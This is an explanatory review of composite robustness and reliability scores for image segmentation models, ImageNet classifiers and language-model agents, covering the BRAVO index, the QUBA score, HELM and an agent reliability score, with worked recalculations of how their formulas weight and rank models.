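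| DINOv2, small | 69.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| DINOv2, giant, with Mask2Former decoder | 49.7 | 92.1 | 64.5 | 70.9 |
| PixOOD with ResNet-101 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| Ensemble C | 64.3 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| DeiT III, small | 62.8 | 47.6 | 54.1 | 55.2 |
| HMSA | 70.6 | 24.2 | 36.0 | 47.4 |

The official runner-up, PixOOD from the Czech Technical University in Prague, scored 61.2, which was 16.7 points behind the winners. The winners' report also lists two entries from other participants that scored 67.8 and 63.5 but do not appear in the official results. The winners were 10.1 points ahead of the better of these.

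Pretraining made a large difference. The winning team trained the small DINOv2 model and DeiT III on Cityscapes in the same way, and both have the same kind of network. But DeiT III had been pretrained only on ImageNet-1K, and its index was almost 16 points lower. Most of the gap came from unknown objects. DeiT III was also much less accurate, with an mIoU of 44.9 per cent compared with 66.5, but its ECE was slightly better, at 1.7 per cent compared with 2.5.

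Training on more labelled street scenes did not have a comparable effect. The Track 2 winner, InternImage-OOD, trained on about 50,000 images from two datasets and scored 62.6. This is not a controlled comparison, because different teams built the two winning models. However, the PixOOD and McGill teams entered both tracks and also saw no notable benefit from additional datasets.

The correlation between semantic and OOD scores was −0.05 among the official results and about 0.04 among the 18 entries in the winners' longer list, so its sign is not meaningful. Seven of those 18 entries come from one team, which makes them a poor sample of segmentation models in general. Still, the two scores can differ widely for a single model, as with HMSA, which had a slightly better semantic score than the winner but one of the worst OOD scores.

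### Where the type of mean changes the order

The giant DINOv2 model with a Mask2Former decoder had the highest mIoU of any entry, 78.2 per cent, and the best OOD score. But its semantic score was only 49.7, which lowered its harmonic mean to 64.5, below the small DINOv2 model's 69.9. An arithmetic mean would have ranked the giant model higher, by 70.9 to 69.9.

That score is low because the model's confidence poorly identified its mistakes, with an AUPR-Error of 23.2 per cent compared with 40.0 for the winner. Kerssies and colleagues suggest that the Mask2Former decoder is better at detecting unknown objects because it predicts a separate mask for each class, which may help it recognise pixels that belong to none of them. They did not establish why the same confidence was so poor at identifying ordinary mistakes.

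Which model is preferable depends on the car's other systems. If another system checks for ordinary labelling mistakes, the Mask2Former version may be the better choice. If the car relies on this one confidence score for everything, the harmonic mean is more suitable. The winner also has the highest arithmetic mean, so it ranks first under either mean.

Combining models with opposite strengths can also raise the harmonic mean more than the arithmetic mean. Ensemble C had a lower semantic score than HMSA alone but a much higher OOD score. Its arithmetic mean was 14 points higher than HMSA's, and its BRAVO index was 25 points higher.

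### Hidden weights in the semantic score

The formula gives the six semantic measures equal weight, but a harmonic mean responds most to the lowest number. The next table shows how much the winner's semantic score would rise if one measure became perfect and the others stayed the same. These gains are calculated here from the winner's published averages, which give a semantic score of 70.1 instead of the official 69.8, probably because the organisers compute the measures separately for each test set before combining them.

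| Measure | Winner's result (%) | Number in the formula | Gain if perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUPR-Error | 40.0 | 40.0 | 14.9 |
| FPR95 | 38.8 | 61.2 | 5.6 |
| mIoU | 76.7 | 76.7 | 2.6 |
| AUROC | 91.4 | 91.4 | 0.8 |
| ECE | 2.0 | 98.0 | 0.2 |
| AUPR-Success | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0.1 |

Cutting ECE from 2 per cent to zero would add only about 0.2 points, while raising AUPR-Error from 40 to 50 per cent would add more than 4. A team with a well-calibrated model therefore has almost no incentive to improve its calibration further.

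AUPR-Error has the most influence on the index but is hard to compare between models. If confidence is no better than chance at finding mistakes, AUPR-Error equals the share of pixels that are wrong. A model that mislabels 20 per cent of pixels therefore starts from a higher level than one that mislabels 5 per cent. The giant DINOv2 model with a linear layer had a better mIoU than the small one (77.6 and 66.5 per cent) and a slightly better AUROC (92.3 and 91.8), but a lower AUPR-Error (39.3 and 45.1). Kerssies and colleagues noticed this pattern and suggested that mistakes may be harder to find when they are rarer.

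This probably affected second place. The PixOOD runner-up had the lowest mIoU in the winners' list, 43.2 per cent, and the highest AUPR-Error, 58.5. Ensemble C finished 0.1 points behind it with an mIoU of 73.9 per cent.

AUPR-Success has the opposite problem, because it is high for any model that labels most pixels correctly. One Mask2Former baseline had an AUPR-Success of 90.4 per cent even though its AUROC was 47.0 per cent, which means its confidence was slightly worse than chance at ranking correct pixels above mislabelled ones.

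### An ensemble with good ranking and poor calibration

Calibration does affect the index when it is very poor. Ensemble C had an AUROC of 92.5 per cent for ranking correct pixels above mislabelled ones, better than the winner's 91.4, and the best FPR95 in the list, but its ECE was 52.7 per cent. It must have been underconfident, because a model that labels most pixels correctly cannot be overconfident by that much. Its two Mask2Former networks were probably the cause. The McGill team's Ensemble A, which contained only one, had an ECE of 38.6 per cent, and the Mask2Former baseline had an ECE of 55.1 per cent.

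Rescaling the ensemble's final confidences could correct this without changing how the pixels rank by confidence, so the other eight measures would stay the same. If its ECE fell to 2 per cent, its semantic score would rise by about 9 points and its index by about 4, as calculated from the published averages. That would have been enough for second place in the official results. The team would have needed labelled images to fit the correction, and the correction might still have worked less well in fog or at night.

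### The 2023 challenge and its single deciding measure

A challenge held a year earlier reported similar measures but did not combine them. *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (Yu, Zuo et al., 2023) describes a competition on MUAD, a synthetic dataset of street scenes with rain, fog, snow and unknown objects. Seventy-three teams registered, and 19 published their results. The organisers reported mIoU, ECE and three measures of OOD detection. Because methods might improve one measure at the expense of another, they ranked entries only by AUROC for unknown objects.

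| Place | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 | ECE | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.16 | 60.53 | 17.22 | Not valid | 48.87 |
| 2 | 95.15 | 63.79 | 14.99 | 7.26 | 51.23 |
| 3 | 91.49 | 60.72 | 22.30 | 6.98 | 53.40 |
| 5 | 85.10 | 44.35 | 39.83 | 6.03 | 64.54 |

The winning team led by 0.01 points of AUROC, although the runner-up did better on AUPR, FPR95 and mIoU. The winner had no valid ECE because its confidence scores were not on a proper 0-to-1 scale. The entry with the highest mIoU came fifth.

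The winning team found that longer training raised mIoU but lowered AUROC, so it took the class labels from networks trained longer and the confidences from networks trained less. It also found regions where most pixels had a confidence below 0.4 and gave every pixel in them the region's lowest value. This helped the ranking of unknown objects, but the resulting confidences no longer described how likely the labels were to be correct.

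A rule like BRAVO's would have changed the result. If the semantic score were the harmonic mean of mIoU and 1 − ECE, and the OOD score were the harmonic mean of AUPR, AUROC and 1 − FPR95, the entries in second and third place would have indices of 71.9 and 71.0. The official winner would have at most 70.8, even with a perfect ECE. These figures are calculated here from the published results.

### Later editions and uses

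The UNCV workshop's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) kept the six test sets and added a third track, in which teams could train only on synthetic images. The workshop held a session on the challenge in June 2025 and planned a concluding round for the ICCV conference later that year.

In *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model*, Kerssies, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) used the test images, but not the index, to test EoMT, a simplified design in which a vision transformer does the segmentation without a separate decoder. The table gives their results in per cent.

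| Model | mIoU, ordinary Cityscapes | mIoU, BRAVO | AUPRC for unknown objects, BRAVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin with Mask2Former | 83.3 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| DINOv2 with adapter and Mask2Former | 84.5 | 78.0 | 68.7 |
| DINOv2 with EoMT | 84.2 | 77.2 | 89.7 |

The three models are almost equally accurate on ordinary scenes but differ much more on the BRAVO images. The separate columns also show that EoMT scores 0.8 points lower in mIoU than the more complex DINOv2 model but 21 points higher in detecting unknown objects. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise keeps its test sets separate, using flares and raindrops for changed conditions and inserted objects for unknown classes.

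The McGill researchers behind the ensemble later questioned how far the DINOv2 result generalises. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) compared DINOv2 with two other networks on real and simulated street scenes, and measured calibration, detection of unknown objects and detection of badly segmented images separately. DINOv2 did not dominate as it had in the challenge, and was not as robust when they trained on one dataset and tested on the other. They caution that they had difficulty training it. They also used a Mask2Former design with every network, whereas the challenge winners used a linear layer. When the winners tried a Mask2Former decoder with the giant DINOv2 model, their index fell from 76.1 to 64.5.

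## The QUBA score: nine qualities of 326 image models

The QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy) covers more qualities and many more models than the BRAVO index, but it leaves out OOD detection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine qualities of 326 publicly available ImageNet-1K classifiers and combined the results into one number that shows how far a model lies above or below the average model.

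### The nine qualities

| Quality | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of ordinary test images classified correctly | Higher |
| Robustness to attacks | Accuracy under two simple attacks, divided by ordinary accuracy | Higher |
| Robustness to corruptions | Accuracy on ImageNet-C, divided by ordinary accuracy | Higher |
| Robustness to new styles | Accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and other renditions, divided by ordinary accuracy | Higher |
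| Calibration error | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Lower |
| Class balance | How similar accuracy and confidence are across classes | Higher |
| Object focus | How little accuracy depends on the background | Higher |
| Shape bias | How often the model goes by an object's shape, not its texture | Higher |
| Parameters | Size of the model, as a stand-in for computing cost | Lower |

Hesse and colleagues call the fourth quality "OOD robustness", but it concerns only known classes. They admit that a stronger shape bias is not always desirable and let users reverse its weight.

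Dividing by ordinary accuracy, which is meant to separate robustness from accuracy, can favour weaker models. CLIP-B/32, a model trained on images and their captions, has a ratio of 1.12 for new styles, and the newer SigLIP2-L/16 has 1.06. Multiplying these ratios by the models' ordinary accuracies of 0.63 and 0.82 gives accuracies of about 0.71 and 0.87 on the restyled images. CLIP-B/32 therefore has the better robustness score but makes more than twice as many mistakes on these images. Ratios can exceed 1 probably because some of the restyled test sets have fewer classes to choose from.

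The calibration figures are much smaller than the ECEs in earlier sections because they are the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of ECE and the adaptive calibration error. The adaptive error is a form of class-wise ECE that covers the probabilities of all 1,000 classes, grouped into equal-mass bins. Most of those probabilities are close to zero, so their errors are tiny. A ResNet-152 with an ECE of about 0.05 has a combined error of only 0.0023. This form of class-wise ECE disagreed with other measures in some of Tao and colleagues' tests.

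### Why two of the four measures are missing

Hesse and colleagues left out OOD detection because the result depends on the detection method added to a model, and the best method can vary from model to model. They could have used plain confidence for every model, as Spratling did by default, but the OpenOOD results showed that any fixed choice favours some designs over others. Without OOD detection, the study can't show whether well-calibrated models are also good at detecting unknown classes.

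The QUBA score does not include certified radii. The benchmark uses only tests that work on a trained ImageNet classifier without further training. Randomized smoothing, a method for computing certified radii, usually requires training on noisy images and far more computing time.

### What different kinds of training change

Hesse and colleagues compared matched groups of models to see how training affects them. In one comparison, 11 models had ordinary training and 11 corresponding models had adversarial training.

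| Quality | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Robustness to attacks | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Robustness to corruptions | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Robustness to new styles | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Calibration error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The ratios mean that the adversarially trained models kept about half of their accuracy under attack and classified roughly 38 per cent of all images correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for the models with ordinary training. The changes in accuracy, robustness to attacks and shape bias were clear, but the rise in calibration error could easily be due to chance.

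The two attacks are too weak to measure the robustness of some other models accurately. One changes the image by a single step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and the other takes ten such steps. Under these attacks, long ordinary training with a modern recipe, A1, appeared to raise robustness from 0.12 to 0.47. An A1 ResNet-50 scored 0.55, against 0.36 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Under the stronger AutoAttack, the A1 models averaged only 0.05, while the adversarially trained models scored 0.68. The A1 recipe probably made the networks' weak points harder for simple attacks to find without removing them.

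Other kinds of training improved several qualities at once. Models that learned from unlabeled images before training fully on ImageNet were more accurate (0.84 compared with 0.81) and more robust to attacks and new styles. Their calibration error was slightly higher, but not significantly. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K collection cut the calibration error of convolutional networks from 0.0048 to 0.0026. Vision-language models such as CLIP kept all of their accuracy on new styles but had an average calibration error of 0.0337, more than seven times that of comparable ordinary models.

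### Which qualities improve together

Across all 326 models, most qualities tend to rise together. The table gives rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two qualities. In the last column, a positive number means models with more of the quality tend to be worse calibrated.

| Quality | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | – | −0.12 |
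| Robustness to attacks | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Robustness to corruptions | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Robustness to new styles | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Class balance | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Object focus | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Shape bias | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Parameters | 0.31 | 0.11 |

Calibration is the main exception. The paper is inconsistent about its link with accuracy, as one passage reports a negative correlation between accuracy and calibration error, while a later one lists only new styles, class balance and shape bias as significantly correlated with calibration error. The published figures support the first passage. The correlation of −0.12 is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but so weak that accuracy barely predicts a model's calibration. The correlations with the other three qualities are larger, and models that do better on those qualities tend to be worse calibrated.

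Robustness isn't a single quality either. Robustness to corruptions correlates strongly with robustness to new styles (0.80), but robustness to attacks is almost uncorrelated with both (0.01 and −0.08).

These correlations depend on which models are in the collection. Convolutional networks that are more robust to attacks tend to be less robust to corruptions, while transformers that are more robust to attacks tend to be more robust to corruptions too. Vision-language models are poorly calibrated but have high class balance and robustness to new styles, so they may account for much of the apparent conflict between calibration and the other two qualities. Many of the 326 models are versions of the same few designs, which makes the p-values too low.

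### How the score works

Hesse and colleagues rejected two simpler ways of combining the nine results. A plain average would mix quantities on very different scales, such as an accuracy of 0.80 and 55 million parameters. Averaging each model's ranks, as Tran and colleagues did for Plex, would hide how much the models differ. Adding models would also change the ranks of the old ones, so scores from different papers would not be comparable.

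Their solution is to measure each result as a distance from the average model, in standard deviations:

QUBA = Σ weight × (result − average) ÷ standard deviation, divided by the sum of the weights

The sign is reversed for calibration error and parameter count, where lower is better. The averages and standard deviations are calculated from the 326 models, leaving out the top and bottom 10 per cent for each quality, and then stay fixed. A score of 1 means a model is, on balance, one standard deviation better than average.

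By default, accuracy, calibration, class balance and parameters each have a weight of 1. The three robustness scores each have a weight of one third, so that together they don't dominate the result. Object focus and shape bias each have a weight of one half because both concern shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it. The weights add up to 6, so calibration counts for one sixth of the score and the three robustness scores together count for another sixth.

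The formula also determines how much of an improvement in one quality offsets a loss in another. The standard deviation is 0.03 for accuracy, 0.0027 for calibration error and 43 million for parameters. Having 43 million fewer parameters can therefore offset a loss of 3 percentage points of accuracy.

| Rank | Model | QUBA | Accuracy | Calibration error | Class balance | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
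| 1 | EVA02-B/14 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.0039 | 0.83 | 87 |
| 2 | Hiera-B-Plus | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.0130 | 0.93 | 69 |
| 3 | ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.0023 | 0.81 | 88 |
| 124 | ViT-B/16 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.0034 | 0.79 | 86 |
| 214 | ResNet-50 | −0.31 | 0.76 | 0.0021 | 0.75 | 25 |
| 243 | CLIP-L/14 | −0.65 | 0.76 | 0.0110 | 0.89 | 427 |

### How a poorly calibrated model came second

Hiera-B-Plus, a transformer, has about six times the calibration error of the ResNet-50 but ranks 212 places higher. The next table shows how both scores are calculated. Distances from the average are in standard deviations, and a positive number is always better.

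| Quality | Average | Standard deviation | Weight | Hiera-B-Plus | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.03 | 1 | 1.7 | −1.3 |
| Robustness to attacks | 0.19 | 0.11 | 1/3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Robustness to corruptions | 0.53 | 0.23 | 1/3 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Robustness to new styles | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1/3 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Calibration error | 0.0045 | 0.0027 | 1 | −3.1 | 0.9 |
| Class balance | 0.78 | 0.02 | 1 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
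| Object focus | 0.93 | 0.02 | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Shape bias | 0.31 | 0.08 | 1/2 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| Parameters (millions) | 55 | 43 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Weighted mean | | | | 1.3 | −0.4 |

The results differ slightly from the published scores of 1.03 and −0.31 because the averages and standard deviations are rounded. Hiera-B-Plus is more than three standard deviations worse than average on calibration, but its class balance outweighs this. Without class balance, its score would be about 0.1, close to an average model's. A sum of distances allows such compensation in full, whereas the harmonic mean in the BRAVO index limits it.

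Poor calibration can directly raise class balance, because half of that measure is based on how much average confidence varies between classes. Suppose the standard deviation between classes is 0.16 for accuracy and 0.20 for confidence. Class balance is then √(0.84 × 0.80), or 0.82. Halving every confidence makes the model badly underconfident and no fairer in any useful sense, but it lowers the standard deviation for confidence to 0.10 and raises class balance to 0.87, a gain of 2.5 standard deviations on the QUBA scale.

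Something like this probably happened with the vision-language models. With 1,000 classes, the adaptive calibration error cannot exceed 0.002, because the average probability and the average frequency of a class are both 0.001. SigLIP2-L/16, which has a class balance of 0.91, has a combined error of 0.0389, so its expected calibration error must be at least 0.0389² ÷ 0.002, or 0.76. A model with an accuracy of 0.82 can be that far off only if it is severely underconfident. Hesse and colleagues suggest instead that such models are balanced because they learned without fixed class labels, which may also contribute. The same effect could have raised the class balance of Hiera-B-Plus, which is far above that of other models with similar accuracy.

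SigLIP2-L/16 ranks last, with a score of −3.45, although it is better than average on seven of the nine qualities. It is 19 standard deviations from the average on size, with 882 million parameters, and nearly 13 on calibration error. These distances are larger because the standard deviations were calculated without the most extreme models. CLIP-L/14 also ranks low mainly because of its size. If parameter count had zero weight, its score would rise from about −0.5 to 1.1, based on the rounded figures. The study used the models' confidences without adjusting them, so temperature scaling might remove much of the penalty for poor calibration.

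### What the stability test covers

To check that their collection was large enough, Hesse and colleagues drew 100 of the 326 models at random and recalculated the averages and standard deviations from those 100. They did this five times and ranked all 326 models each time. The average rank correlation between the rankings was 0.97.

This shows that the overall order doesn't depend much on which of these models set the scale. It is weaker evidence about the top places, because the first five scores are close together, between 0.94 and 1.08, while the lowest in the collection is −3.45. All the samples came from the same collection, so they don't show what would happen with a new generation of models. The weights and the tests for each quality stayed the same throughout.

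In a separate check, doubling the weight of one quality or group of qualities usually left similar models in the top five. The exception was class balance, where models from the Hiera family dominated the top five.

Replacing the two simple attacks with AutoAttack had a much larger effect, putting adversarially trained models in all of the top five places. The QUBA score of one of them, a ConvNeXt-B, rose from 0.36 to 1.45. Nearly all the ordinary models failed under AutoAttack, so average robustness to attacks fell to 0.04 and the standard deviation to 0.03. The ConvNeXt-B, at 0.72, was about 23 standard deviations above average. This alone added about 1.3 points to its QUBA score, although robustness to attacks has only one eighteenth of the total weight.

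AutoAttack correctly showed that the A1 models, which had looked robust under simpler attacks, are not. Hesse and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack doesn't suit their benchmark and note that users could lower its weight, but the problem comes at least as much from using standard deviations to score a quality that most models lack and a few have in abundance.

### Whether the score mostly measures capability

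If most qualities improve with accuracy, a composite score may largely measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised this concern about AI safety benchmarks in general in *Safetywashing*, a term they use for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. For language models, they combined 12 standard tests into a capability score and calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. For image classifiers, they measured capability by ImageNet accuracy. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability.

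The correlation between calibration and accuracy often depended on how calibration was measured. Among 44 image classifiers, accuracy had a correlation of 0.985 with the Brier score but only 0.15 with the RMS calibration error (both reversed so that higher is better). Ren and colleagues therefore recommend the RMS error for comparing the calibration of different models. Its weak correlation with accuracy agrees well with the −0.12 found in the QUBA study.

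Ren and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of difficult photographs, but −0.42 with accuracy under a repeated gradient attack. The QUBA study found a positive correlation of 0.44 between accuracy and robustness to attacks. Ren and colleagues tested 63 adversarially trained models, whereas most of the 326 models in the QUBA study had no such training, and many got their robustness scores because the attacks were weak.

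Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low, and the tests of language-model capability correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. By this standard, object focus (0.72) is close to being another measure of accuracy. Robustness to corruptions (0.62) is nearly as close, even after it is divided by ordinary accuracy. Tran and colleagues found a similar pattern among the tasks in Plex.

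The QUBA score as a whole is less predictable from accuracy, partly because it penalises size and poor calibration. The A1 ResNet-50 is more accurate than the original (0.80 compared with 0.76) but has a lower QUBA score (−0.43 compared with −0.31). Still, the top five models all have accuracies of at least 0.85, well above the average of 0.80. An engineer choosing a model may not care whether its robustness comes from a safety method or from better training in general, but the difference matters more to a funder who wants to know whether a safety method achieved anything beyond what better training would.

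### Why adding models can change a ranking

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, examine the problem with ranks that led Hesse and colleagues to use fixed averages. They compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks rank models by how often each one beats another on a task. In their example, three models compete on nine tasks:

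| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after model D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A and B have 10 wins each and C has 7. After D joins, B has 19 wins, A has 16 and C has 9, so B is ahead of A. (The paper gives A one win too many, which doesn't affect the order.) A and B perform exactly as before, but B gains more wins because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on only six.

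Arrow's impossibility theorem, from voting theory, implies that a rule based only on ranks can always avoid this only if it lets one task decide everything or ignores a unanimous verdict. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive additions to 11 existing rank-based benchmarks. In more than half of the benchmarks, some leading model could move by at least half the length of the list of leading models. These are worst cases, so a typical addition would change the ranking less.

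The theorem doesn't apply to benchmarks that average scores, as QUBA does. On seven such benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt tested a different change, replacing some of the correct labels in a task with random ones. This moves the models' scores on the task closer together but keeps their order, so the task has less influence on the average. The more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking could change (a correlation of 0.96).

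Recalculating QUBA's averages and standard deviations would largely protect it from this change, because dividing by a smaller standard deviation spreads the scores out again. But the score would then depend on the current collection of models. If newer models all had a calibration error close to 0.002, for example, the standard deviation would shrink and small differences in calibration would count for much more. Keeping the old values avoids this, but a score of 1 would still mean one standard deviation better than the average of these 326 models, however much later models improve.

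## Language models and agents: from HELM to the agent reliability score

Most of the composite scores so far concern classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model writes free text instead. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a booking database, so it can also take actions. To cancel a passenger's flight, an airline's agent may look up the booking, check the refund rules, ask the passenger to confirm and then change the database. It can word its messages and order its steps in many ways.

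### Confidence, unfamiliar inputs and small changes in text

A language model also uses softmax, but only to choose the next token, which is a word or part of a word. "Your flight is cancelled" and "I've cancelled your flight" mean the same but have separate probabilities, so a sentence's probability doesn't measure how likely it is to be true. Many companies also don't give customers these probabilities. Evaluators therefore often ask a model to state its confidence, as in Humanity's Last Exam.

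OOD detection is harder to define, because there is no agreed set of unfamiliar inputs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. They don't use the classical engineering definition of reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. That definition requires a known range of demands and a clear idea of failure, and failure is less clear for an agent because it can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route.

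Researchers also have no agreed limit on how much a test may change a text. A photo of a stop sign still looks like a stop sign if each pixel value changes by at most 8. In a text, adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a complete rewording may leave its meaning intact. Tests of language models therefore tend to use changes meant to preserve the meaning, which a person or another model must write or check.

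### HELM's seven metrics

In 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), an influential early attempt to measure several qualities of language models together. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their work on agents, credits HELM with evaluating dozens of models on seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

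HELM measured calibration with ECE, using the probabilities that models assigned to their answers. For robustness, it made small edits to each question, such as adding typos, and counted the worst result across the versions. This resembles accuracy under attack, except that HELM did not search for the most damaging edit.

Liang and colleagues ranked models on each of the seven metrics by how often each model beat another across the tests, and did not merge the metrics into one score. A weakness of such rankings is that adding a new model can change the order of the old ones, as Zhang and Hardt's example of models A, B and C shows.

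### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues extended this approach to agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files or calculations, each with one short correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 had known errors.

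In the paper, the agent attempts every task five times under identical conditions, then again with reworded instructions, tool failures and reformatted data. After each task, it sees a record of its own work and states its confidence from 0 to 100. Anyone who uses a commercial model can measure confidence this way, but they often can't use methods based on the model's internal probabilities.

The results give twelve metrics, all from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

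| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 − the average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − the average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
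| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures ÷ ordinary accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with reformatted data ÷ ordinary accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ ordinary accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
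| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC for ranking successes above failures by confidence |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − the average severity of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation |

Of the four measures for image classifiers, only calibration carries over directly to agents. AUROC here measures how well successes are separated from failures, not familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The robustness ratios take the place of corruption error, and no measure corresponds to a certified radius. Rabanser and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks.

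### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result, right or wrong, each time it attempts a task. Over five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if the results split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent with 60 per cent accuracy could therefore have perfect consistency if it always solved the same 60 per cent of tasks, and its users could learn which tasks to give it.

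The first version of the paper used a different estimate of variance, which gave zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. Four readers noticed the mistake. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, explains the correction.

The score still depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on each run would average 0.20 over five runs and 0.33 over three. The dashboard's τ-bench results for several models fit three runs per task, not five. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5 per cent corresponds to 62 successes in 78 attempts (three runs per task), but no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (five runs per task) rounds to that figure.

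Two metrics compare an agent's steps across runs, one by the types of action and the other by their order. Suppose an agent looks up the passenger, then the flight, and then changes the booking, but in another run it looks up the flight first. Both runs contain the same types of action, so the type metric is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the three steps, so the order metric is 0.33. Agents generally scored higher on types than on order. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a weakness in planning, though a different order may do no harm.

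Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways. Costs also varied considerably between runs, especially on GAIA.

### The robustness ratio

As in the QUBA score, each robustness metric divides accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy. Suppose rewording the instructions lowers one agent's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81 and another's from 0.30 to 0.27. Both agents have a prompt robustness of 0.9, even though the first agent's errors almost double, from 10 to 19 per cent of tasks, while the second's rise only from 70 to 73 per cent.

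The ratio is also capped at 1, so an agent that happens to do better after rewording gets the same score as one whose accuracy doesn't change. A weak agent can easily look robust. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku solved only 20.5 per cent of tasks, but its robustness was 0.98, slightly higher than GPT-5.5's 0.97.

Most agents handled tool failures well. On Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents have a fault robustness of at least 0.95. The test may be too easy, however. The software selects 20 per cent of calls for a fault, but according to the published pseudocode, it then retries each of these calls itself up to three times, with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. All three retries fail in 10.5 per cent of cases, so the agent would see an error on only about 2 per cent of its calls.

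Reworded instructions caused more problems. For each task, GPT-4o wrote five versions of the instructions in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, fragments and typing errors. Prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording harms performance less on τ-bench because the agent has fewer possible actions to choose from. On GAIA, an agent that slightly misreads the instructions can start an entirely different web search.

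### The overall score

The overall reliability score is a plain average of three of the four dimensions:

consistency = (outcome + actions + resources) ÷ 3

robustness = (faults + environment + prompts) ÷ 3

reliability = (consistency + robustness + Brier) ÷ 3

"Actions" is the average of the two metrics for types and order. Predictability uses only the Brier metric because that metric already reflects calibration and discrimination. The table shows three models on τ-bench, with figures from Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* entries.

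| Model | Accuracy (%) | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

About five-sixths of the difference in reliability between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 comes from predictability. The dimensions are weighted equally, but agents differ much more on predictability than on the others. In the dashboard's averages over both benchmarks, predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, consistency from 0.69 to 0.84 and robustness from 0.84 to 0.99.

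Predictability is also hard to separate from accuracy. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier metric equals its accuracy, so its predictability score rises just because it solves more tasks.

### Small gains over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Models from all three companies had similar results.

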